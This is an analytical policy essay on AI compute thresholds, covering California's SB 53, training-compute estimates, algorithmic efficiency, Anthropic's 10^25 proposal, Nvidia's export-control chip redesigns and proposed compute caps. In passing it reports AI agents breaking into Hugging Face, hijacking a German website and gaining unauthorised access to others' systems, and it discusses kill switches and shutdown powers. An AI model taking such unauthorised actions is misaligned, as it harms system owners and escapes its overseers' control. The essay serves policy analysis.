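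On 18 September, Newsom addressed the incident definition separately in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*. He asked for recommendations within two months on changing the law, including widening the definition to cover the recent losses of control. He also asked about putting independent inspectors inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers, having outsiders verify their safety frameworks, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. The order does not mention the compute line.

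The line would matter more under such a law than it does now. A developer just above 10^26 currently has to publish some documents and report very serious incidents. Heim and Koessler's principle is that duties based on a crude measure should be light, so California would need a better measure before it also required inspectors on site.

The state's report came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends baseline standards for all AI developers, independent testing throughout training and use, wider incident reporting, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap AI systems that design their own successors.

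The governor's summary gives no compute figure and doesn't define "AI developer." Taken literally, "all AI developers" would remove the 10^26 line for the baseline standards and cover everyone from OpenAI to individual students. A bill would presumably need some cutoff, and compute would again be an obvious candidate. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)).

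Eight days earlier, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, had published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to carrying out the law. It defends SB 53's basic approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the state checks what they claim, and presents the law as a way to collect evidence for later rules. It also counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years, and says the state should make sure it is told enough about serious incidents. If SB 53's main purpose is to collect evidence, it failed badly in the Hugging Face case, because the state learned about the most important AI incident of the year from a company's announcement.

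New York and Illinois have since passed laws that Snow described as very similar to SB 53, and the Carnegie report says SB 53 inspired them. The similarity spares companies from meeting three different sets of rules. But if New York and Illinois copied California's definitions closely, all three states may have the same gap.

### What a different test would have changed

California could have given an official the power to bring in individual models below the line, as the European Commission can. It could also have used a developer-based test, which covers all of a company's models once the company itself qualifies, for example because it spends a great deal on AI research. Either would have helped only in combination with a wider definition of an incident:

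| | Current definition of an incident | Wider definition that includes break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Model above 10^26 | Probably not reportable | Reportable |
| Model below 10^26, current law | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Model below 10^26, brought in by an official or a developer-based test | Probably not reportable | Reportable |

A power to designate models would have helped little in July. An official can designate only a model that the state knows about, and the most capable model in the break-in was an internal prototype. Before the test, OpenAI would have had to tell the state about the prototype and the official would have had to designate it.

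The Attorney General lost the power to change the definition of a large developer, not a power to designate one. Changing the definition normally takes months. The power couldn't have made the July incident reportable, but with it the Attorney General could have started work on a new definition in August instead of waiting for a new Legislature.

A test based on the developer would have covered the prototype automatically. Asset-size thresholds for American banks work this way, applying to the whole bank rather than to each loan. SB 53's revenue rule is partly such a test, but revenue counts only if the company also has a frontier model, and the duty to report incidents applies only to frontier models.

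Such a test has its own errors, since it would miss a small company with a dangerous model and raise false alarms by making a large one report on harmless models. Research spending is also harder for an outsider to check than compute, because accountants can disagree about what counts as AI research. A sensible rule might cover any developer that meets either test, so that only companies small in both respects are left out. That would add to the false alarms, which matters little while the duties are light.

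Wiener thinks SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the break-in because it could apply in several ways. He may be right about its definition of an incident, which differed from SB 53's. But the bill's original compute and cost figures would still have been in force in July 2026, so if OpenAI's models were below 10^26, it would probably not have covered them either.

A report on the July break-in would have given the state little warning, because developers have 15 days from discovery to file one and OpenAI went public within about a week of the attack. A report on the irregular activity that OpenAI had detected in May, according to Mission Local, could have been more useful. If the law had required one within 15 days, the state would have received it by mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. The state might not have known how to respond, but it could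 have asked questions.

Voluntary disclosure can also fail altogether. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident that the company had not disclosed, in which its agents hijacked a German website in May.

A wider definition could overwhelm the emergency office with trivial reports, as opponents usually object, but Anthropic's search suggests that this depends on how wide the definition is. The 141,000 logs could have produced thousands of reports if every odd action in a test were reportable, but would have produced three if only unauthorised access to somebody else's systems were reportable.

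Guru told the hearing that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model. She asked whether California should lower its threshold, now that less capable models were also doing dangerous things.

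## Leading models trained below 10^26 operations

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them were more capable than any model released before. A model can therefore be among the best in the world and still fall below California's threshold, even if its developer made no effort to avoid the law.

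### What Anthropic disclosed

The figure comes from a post about a different measure, the errors a model makes in predicting text. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, then clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. The figure therefore seems to cover the same stages of training as California's law.

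Neither man gave a total for any single model or explained how Anthropic counts operations, and the method could make a large difference to the total. For example, if a smaller Claude model learned partly from a larger one's output, its total might or might not include the operations that produced that output.

"Most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute as a hobby and replied in the backslashN thread, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. If one of them did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, but the law would not require it to publish the same facts about its smaller models or to report incidents that involved only those.

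Nesov's own estimates show how an outsider can go wrong. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, with 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each parameter. After the disclosure he changed this to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each. The 6ND rule gives the totals:

old guess: 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) = 3.0 × 10^26

new guess: 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) = 7.3 × 10^25

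He had based his estimate partly on what Anthropic seemed to earn on each answer, which meant assuming how fully its chips were used. If the chips sit idle more often than he thought, a smaller model could cost as much to run as the one he had estimated. He had also assumed that Anthropic trained with 8-bit numbers, but now thinks it used 16-bit ones, which the same chips process about half as fast. The new guess could be wrong too, since he chose it to fit what Anthropic had said. Forecasts of how many models exceed 10^26 operations depend on similar estimates, so they may also be too high.

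### Getting more from the same number of operations

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, whether through cleaner data or through designs that waste fewer operations. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then related capability to compute:

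capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average from comparing models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in each generation differ in size but share the same training recipe. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep capability the same while b rises by that much, the natural logarithm of compute has to fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, which means cutting compute to about a sixth every year.

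The same figures suggest that a developer that never increased its compute would still gain about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the 0.55 units that the leading models gained. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60 to 80 percent for this share. Both estimates are consistent with Kaplan's statement.

Reinforcement learning is part of the explanation. The EU and California both count its operations, but these can improve a particular skill much more than the same number used to train on general text. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The speedup came around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason before they answer. This is consistent with reinforcement learning having contributed, though other things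 also changed in those years.

Distillation lets a small model learn abilities from a larger one that has already been trained. Suppose a developer spends 10^26 operations training a model with 300 billion active parameters, then has it write a trillion tokens of worked solutions. Writing them takes 2 × (3 × 10^11) × 10^12, or 6 × 10^23, operations. A second model, with 20 billion active parameters, trains on those solutions and 19 trillion tokens of ordinary text, which takes another 2.4 × 10^24. The EU's rules count both of these amounts but not the first model's training, so the second model's total is 3.0 × 10^24, less than a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold. The small model won't be as good as the large one at everything, but it can be far better than its total suggests. Nesov thinks Opus 4.8 may have learned from Mythos in a similar way.

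The last reason is that extra computation after training can also improve a model's answers. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce a token, so a 500-token answer takes about 10^14. If the user instead lets it reason for 50,000 tokens, tries the problem 20 times and keeps the best attempt, the total is 2 × 10^17 operations, 2,000 times as many, and the model may solve a problem that the short answer got wrong. This is about one sixty-millionth of the 1.2 × 10^25 operations that training such a model might take, and neither the EU nor California counts any of it toward its threshold.

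A regulator couldn't easily add answer-time compute to the total, because users decide how much to use, sometimes years after training ends. Answer-time compute also makes a model's capability harder to define. Several entries on Ho and colleagues' scale are for a model with a particular reasoning allowance, such as Claude Opus 4 with 16,000 tokens.

### How fast a fixed line decays

If the compute needed for an ability falls sixfold each year, the amount needed after t years is:

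compute needed = (compute needed today) ÷ 6^t

If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, and less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. A law with a threshold of 10^26 would stop covering new models with that ability almost immediately.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models, their central estimate was 9, with a range of 3 to 40. To show how much the rate matters, the second row of the table uses the older estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months.

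| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Needed after one year | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| None (lowest estimate) | 10^26 | Never |
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 × 10^25 | 30 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 months |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 13 months |
| 50-fold (highest estimate) | 2.0 × 10^24 | 7 months |

Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which was estimated from only twelve Llama models. The central estimates are a fivefold reduction for the first generation, fourfold for the second and twentyfold for Llama 3.1. The researchers are suspicious of the last result but had no good reason to leave it out. Without it, going from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would take about a year and a half. The lowest estimate is hard to believe, since DeepSeek matched its own model within a year using less than half the compute.

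Even a correct average rate of improvement would not apply to every model. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a mixture of experts saves almost no compute at 10^20 operations but makes a run at 10^25 four times as efficient. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this and assumed one rate for every scale. If Davidson is right, the compute needed for a given ability might fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations fairly quickly but take longer to reach 10^23, which a university could afford.

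Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn from a stronger model, from this calculation, so their rate describes developers who start from scratch. A developer who can use distillation could get below 10^26 operations sooner than that rate implies.

Their scale is also built mostly from tests of skills such as mathematics and reasoning. A regulator would care much more about the ability to help someone make a weapon, which could spread to smaller models faster or more slowly than the average ability.

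### Does compute still rank models?

Triage only requires that training compute rank the models that exist at a given time roughly by capability, so that the regulator examines the more capable ones first. The same amount of compute doesn't need to indicate the same capability in 2026 as in 2023.

Training compute predicts capability well among models built with the same training recipe. Across all models whose training compute is known, capability still rises with the logarithm of compute. Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capability. Comparing developers who use different methods at the same time is a harder test of that proxy.

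By this equation, ten times more compute adds 0.39 units of capability, as much as 15 months of better algorithms. Doubling compute adds 0.12 units, or less than five months' worth. A developer whose methods are five months ahead of a rival's could therefore use half the compute and still produce the better model. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models in their data were within about 0.2 units of one another, a gap that a threefold difference in compute would produce. Compute should easily distinguish a model trained with 10^26 operations from one trained with 10^24, but it can't rank the ten best.

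Sometimes a model trained with much less compute scores higher. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025 and GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, a month later. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o3-mini scores 2.29 at its high setting and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model, but o3-mini almost certainly took much less. It had learned to reason at length before answering, which helps on the mathematical tests that the scale favours. For writing a letter, some users might have preferred GPT-4.5.

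A regulator that wants to examine 20 models could still reasonably start with the year's 20 largest by training compute. It would miss some capable smaller models but do much better than by choosing at random. A fixed threshold is a poor way to choose them, because the number of models above it may not match the number the regulator wants to examine. Kaplan's disclosure is therefore better evidence that 10^26 operations is the wrong threshold than that compute is useless for choosing models.

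The regulator would also need accurate compute totals, which developers below the threshold have no duty to report. Nesov's two guesses for Opus 4 differ by a factor of four. That is more than the compute gap that would separate the best model from the tenth best, so outside estimates can't replace developers' reports.

### Hooker's and Ball's objections

Two critics made much of this argument in 2024, when hardly any models had reached even the EU's threshold. Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, doubted that compute was a stable guide to risk, because small models were regularly outperforming much larger ones from a year or two before. She also thought that governments were overestimating how well anyone could predict which abilities would appear at which scale. She recommended thresholds that change as the field does, along with other measures of risk.

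In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball put more weight on incentives. His argument rests on the difference between banks, which want to grow, and AI developers, which want to spend less on compute. Start-ups and universities economise because they have little to spend, and the largest companies do so because even a small percentage saving is worth millions. A threshold gives developers another reason to use less compute.

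This problem differs from gaming because a developer that finds a way to train a model with less compute has done nothing a regulator would want to forbid, yet the threshold still becomes less effective. When banks worded a guarantee to avoid a capital charge, regulators could at least try to close the loophole.

Ball thought that if governments kept raising a threshold to follow the largest models, it would cover only a few big companies while smaller ones reached the same abilities with less compute. This would do little for safety, in his view, because the big companies already took testing seriously. If governments left the threshold alone, falling prices would make much of the industry subject to it, which he thought would cost too much. OpenAI's models have since broken into Hugging Face, which weakens his point about the big companies.

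He also leaves out a third future, in which regulators lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler say that regulators should update thresholds and combine them with other metrics, and a threshold used as a filter can be lowered as well as raised. At the sixfold rate, a threshold that started at 10^26 operations would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two and 4.6 × 10^23 after three to keep covering models of the same ability. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a training run of 4.6 × 10^23 operations would cost about $320,000, and it would cost less now. By then the rule would apply to universities and small start-ups, and it would flag far more models than anybody could examine.

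Lowering the threshold can therefore help a regulator for a few years at most. After that, the regulator needs another test to narrow the set of models, such as the size of the company or what the model can do. Ball would have kept a duty to report at the frontier, but objected to using compute to trigger anything more. His position is fairly close to Heim and Koessler's use of compute as a first filter. The main disagreement is about what should happen to a model after it is flagged.

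### Anthropic's proposal for 10^25

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a rule that combines compute with the size of the company. Under Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a developer would be covered only if it met two conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

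Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes heavier duties than California's. Developers would have to test their models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed a severe risk, with fines based on the company's worldwide revenue. According to the framework, dangerous models may eventually need less compute, and a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

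David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects to the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. In October, when a draft bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress, he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post). On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation, Sacks said that the rules would burden smaller firms and independent developers, while richer laboratories could easily absorb the cost, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The same article estimates that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

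Three invented developers, one of them listed twice as it grows, show whom the June proposal would cover:

| | Largest model | AI revenue | AI research spending | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 3 × 10^25 | $40 million | $300 million | No |
| The same start-up, three years later | 3 × 10^26 | $600 million | $700 million | Yes |
| Large software company with small models | 5 × 10^24 | $5 billion | $2 billion | No |
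| Small laboratory with very efficient methods | 8 × 10^24 | $20 million | $100 million | No |

The first row answers most of Sacks's objection, at least as it applies to the June proposal. A small firm could train a model with well over 10^25 operations and have no obligations under that proposal. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* says the two conditions would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. The rule would apply to Anthropic and its richest competitors but not to start-ups, so it seems poorly suited to protecting Anthropic from start-ups.

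The hundredfold gap also looks doubtful. Four days after Sacks spoke, Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 operations, so for those models the gap is less than tenfold. A threshold of 10^27 would have excluded all of them, including the ones that advanced the frontier. Larger models are probably coming. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big training run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, could take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. But a threshold set near the size of the largest model would cover that model and miss others that are nearly as good but take less compute to train.

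Sacks's word "eventually" is easier to defend. At 2024 prices a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, which a firm with $500 million in revenue can easily afford. The compute condition will exclude fewer companies every year, so the law will have to rely almost entirely on the size condition. If the dollar amounts stay fixed while the industry grows, they will cover more and more companies, as the $10 billion threshold for American banks did. A start-up would also take on all the duties at once when it crossed $500 million, unless the law phased them in. Congress could address both problems by indexing the amounts and starting with lighter duties.

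The small laboratory in the last row is a more serious problem for the proposal, and Sacks doesn't raise it. The laboratory meets neither condition, but its model could still be as capable as the best models of the year before. Every restriction that protects small firms from the rules makes it more likely that a capable model will escape them. Anthropic's choice is defensible because the duties are heavy, and an agency should probably not have the power to block releases by every start-up. But somebody would have to watch the models that the rule leaves out, perhaps through a much lighter duty to report for any developer that met either condition. That duty would cover the start-up and the large software company, but not the small laboratory.

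The condition on research spending seems to cover, by accident, the experiments that a single model's compute total mostly leaves out. Developers use a lot of compute on these experiments to find better methods. Kaplan writes that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though final training runs have been smaller than outsiders thought. A company's research budget may therefore be a better sign of who will build the next leading model than the compute total of the last one, although there is more room to dispute how research spending is counted.

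Sacks's October post was about the draft bill, which may not define a covered developer the same way as the June framework. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft also left some safety advocates "viscerally angry" because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. If the final text requires both conditions, the start-up in the first row will not be covered until it is large, but if either condition is enough, Sacks is right about that start-up.

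## Chips redesigned to fit under US export limits

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China. By early November, the American chip designer Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip that had the same processing speed as a restricted one but needed no licence. Nvidia deliberately kept the chip below the export threshold and said so, whereas a developer can end up below a compute threshold simply by saving money.

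The US export rule covered chips rather than training runs, but it used a computing threshold as a limit. Exporters needed a licence for any chip above the threshold, and the government would normally refuse one.

### The October 2022 rule

The government wanted to stop China from using AI and supercomputers to modernise its armed forces. It could not see what a chip would do once it reached China, so it used the chip's specifications as a proxy. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip fell under the main restriction only if it met both of these conditions:

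- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
- Its processing performance was 4,800 or more.

The second figure comes from a simple formula:

processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Link speed matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave them idle for longer.

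Nvidia's datasheet for the A100 gives 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a score of 4,992, and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 therefore narrowly met both conditions. Slowing its arithmetic by 4 percent would have exempted it from the restriction, but Nvidia instead cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chip as the A800. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* (2023) confirms that this was the only difference.

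The newer H100 exceeded the performance limit by much more. Nvidia (2023) lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the server version, but that figure assumes a shortcut that skips half the numbers. The rule doesn't count the shortcut, so the chip's score is about 15,800. Getting below 4,800 would have required cutting the chip's speed by more than two thirds. Nvidia instead cut the speed of its links from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and called this version the H800.

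Nvidia also nearly removed the H800's ability to do double-precision arithmetic, which scientists need for simulations but AI training hardly uses. A laboratory modelling nuclear explosions would therefore have lost much more than an AI company by buying an H800 instead of an H100.

Nvidia moved quickly partly because it had been under a similar order since August. The A800 was in production by the end of October, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The report quotes Nvidia as saying the chip "meets the US Government's clear test for reduced export control". About $400 million of sales in China were at risk in that quarter.

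An analyst quoted in ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List* called the A800's slower links a significant downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips. If each step of a training run took 10 seconds of arithmetic and 3 seconds of waiting for data on A100s, the wait on A800s would rise to 4.5 seconds, and the step would take 14.5 seconds instead of 13. The customer could roughly make up for this by buying 12 percent more chips, or by writing software that moves data during the arithmetic.

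### The October 2023 rule

A year later the government concluded that chips outside the rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) announced that link speed would no longer count. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if it met either of two conditions:

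- Its total processing performance, calculated much as before, was 4,800 or more.
- Its total processing performance was 1,600 or more and its performance density was 5.92 or more.

Performance density is a chip's total processing performance divided by the area of its processing circuits in square millimetres. It makes it harder for a designer to avoid the rule by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. Nvidia's A100 has a total processing performance of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.04. If Nvidia cut the design in half, each half would score 2,496 but still have a density of 6.04, and would need a licence. Quarters would score 1,248 each and would not need one. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that chips on one circuit board count together, so each quarter would need its own board and the customer would have to buy and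 connect four times as many boards.

Exporters had to give officials 25 days' notice to review sales of somewhat weaker data-centre chips to China. This tier covered chips with a performance between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. It also covered the most powerful gaming chips, while weaker gaming chips were exempt. The notice requirement was closer to triage than the full licence requirement was, because a chip's specifications triggered a review instead of nearly always deciding the outcome.

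The A800 and H800 were both above 4,800, and Lenovo withdrew its A800 products within days of the announcement. Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20:

| | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.4 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |

The H20 was 1 percent below the 2,400 threshold. It used the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with much of it switched off, which kept its density down to about 2.9. Since link speed no longer counted, Nvidia restored the full 900 gigabytes per second. The rule didn't measure memory speed either, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100.

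Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the rule, as it had the A800, but this time customers lost far more computing power. It would take almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. Nvidia had mostly gamed the rule with the A800, whereas the H20 was a much worse chip for training. The H20 was still good at running finished models, because a chip producing an answer spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, and the H20's memory was fast.

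### What DeepSeek did with the H800

The best public account of training on these chips is DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train the model, which had 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the 6ND rule, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek reported results comparable with those of the leading closed models of the time.

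Pre-training took 2.66 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged about 340 trillion useful operations per second. That is 35 percent of the H800's top speed for 16-bit numbers, within the usual range for large runs, so the slow links don't seem to have severely limited the training. But the 35 percent figure overstates how fully the chips were used, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can process twice as fast.

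To manage the traffic between chips, DeepSeek also devoted 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to communication and designed the model so that each token needed data from at most four machines. Some of this would have been necessary with H100s too. DeepSeek probably lost some computing power and a good deal of engineers' time because of the rule, but it still trained a leading model.

### Redesign, smuggling and renting

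CSET describes Nvidia's chips for China as "legally developed", and the chip in DeepSeek's account was legal to sell there when it came out. If the US government thinks such a chip is too powerful, it can change the specifications in the rule, as it did in 2023.

Smuggling needs a different remedy because smugglers sell chips that already exceed the export limits, so better limits would not stop them. Governments need investigators, checks on buyers and perhaps ways to track where chips end up. American officials were still dealing with smuggling in November 2026, when Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that his resignation followed scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting advanced chips to China.

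The 2023 rule restricted chip sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but CSET pointed out that the companies could still rent computing power from cloud providers in other countries. Like redesigning chips, renting can be lawful, and a rule change can close the gap. But to enforce the new rule, officials need to know who is using a distant data centre, which is much harder to find out than a chip's speed.

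### The rules in late 2026

The limit has moved several times since the H20. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy for much more powerful chips. Under it, officials decide case by case whether to allow exports to China of chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

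The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than six times the H20's score, and the MI325X scores about 20,900. The government seems to have set this limit to fit products that already existed. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a new one designed for China would not qualify for case-by-case review.

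An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment, exports of a chip to China can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and the recipient must screen remote users. These conditions make the review look more like triage, although The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the Bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up approvals.

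In July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences came in August. Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

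The US government has also tightened the rules on Chinese companies abroad. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips go elsewhere. In mid-November, the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule on renting chips remotely. Tang reports that it requires foreign data centres serving companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion.

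### Would the same remedy work for training runs?

The 2022 rule quickly failed at its main purpose because Chinese companies could still buy chips almost as good for training as the restricted ones. The government closed this gap after about a year. Companies kept the chips already delivered, but the next compliant chip was far weaker. A limit that firms design around can still work if it is based on the right measure and the regulator keeps correcting it.

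The A800's redesign was easier to detect because Nvidia published the chip's specifications, and reporters compared it with the A100 using a Chinese distributor's website. A training run leaves no comparable product to inspect. The number of operations is in the developer's own records, and if the developer owns its data centres, there is no cloud provider to confirm the figure.

Even with chips, officials can't always see the design. CSET says factories making chips for other firms lack the technology to check designs against the performance limits, so they rely mainly on what customers tell them. Under the 2023 rule, factories were to investigate further if a customer wanted a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and a certain type of fast memory. A regulator of training runs would probably need similar warning signs.

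Nvidia sold the same chip designs for months or years, so a new rule could stop later sales. A developer, however, needs to train a model only once. A new rule can still restrict the model's use if the developer runs it on its own servers, but correcting the threshold comes too late if the developer has already published the model for anyone to download.

To get below the export limit, Nvidia had to sell a slower chip, whereas a developer can get below a training threshold by training more efficiently, without giving anything up. But Nvidia stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in sales a quarter if it stayed above the limit. Today's training thresholds give developers no comparable motive, though a cap on training would.

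AI developers could similarly use the legal definitions of a single model or training run to stay below a threshold without reducing the risk. None is publicly known to have done so. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came close to the EU's threshold, but there is no public evidence that the threshold influenced its size. Developers publish too few compute totals for anyone to check whether models cluster just below a threshold, as researchers did with banks, so the absence of known cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

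## Proposals to cap compute itself

None of the AI laws described so far limits how large a model developers may train. Since 2025, several groups have proposed rules that would do so or would limit computing in some other way. Most of these groups want to slow AI development as a whole so that research on overseeing AI systems has time to catch up. They have some support inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier".

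### A ceiling on each training run

The simplest design caps the number of operations in a single training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system of this kind, called a "Compute Pause Button".

They don't settle on a number, but they mention two figures that would trigger closer scrutiny under other proposals: 10^25 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster of chips. A cluster that fast would reach 10^25 operations in about 28 hours at top speed, or in two to four days at the usual efficiency. A limit on cluster speed would therefore do little to enforce a ceiling on training runs. To enforce one, somebody would have to count the operations over time.

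Chips would track some of the compute used. Manufacturers could build in tamper-proof caps, or make chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence. A global register would track where chips went, sellers would check their buyers, and governments could restrict production and exports. The researchers compare this system to income tax, where employers withhold tax before paying staff and auditors look for evasion afterwards. Ideally, a run above the ceiling would be physically impossible. If a developer managed one anyway, regulators could seize its chips or fine the data centre. The researchers accept that not all of these mechanisms are ready, especially those that require hardware changes.

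Supporters of a compute cap prefer it to tests of dangerous abilities because testers can only look for dangers they have thought of. But better algorithms would soon make any fixed ceiling too high, so they want a panel of experts to revise it using tests of general ability. Suppose the ceiling is 10^25 operations and the best model trained with that much compute scores 60 on a broad set of tests. If a new model scores 60 after only 5 × 10^24 operations, the panel could halve the ceiling. The objection to testing applies less here, because these tests can show that training has become more efficient without identifying any particular danger. Until the panel acts, though, developers training at the ceiling can build more capable models than it was supposed to allow.

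### Minimum shares for customers and safety

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives four options for slowing AI development in the United States. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call their proposals tentative and say they spent most of a week on them.

The first option is a temporary pause on training, which the government could impose by requiring companies to spend all their compute on running finished models for customers.

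The second option would let training resume within limits. A company might have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else, including training more capable models. Outside auditors with extensive access to the company would check the split. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25 percent, so any other research it hid there would be revealed to competitors, and the auditors would not have to decide whether each project was really about safety. The government would measure how capable the best models were becoming and adjust the minimums.

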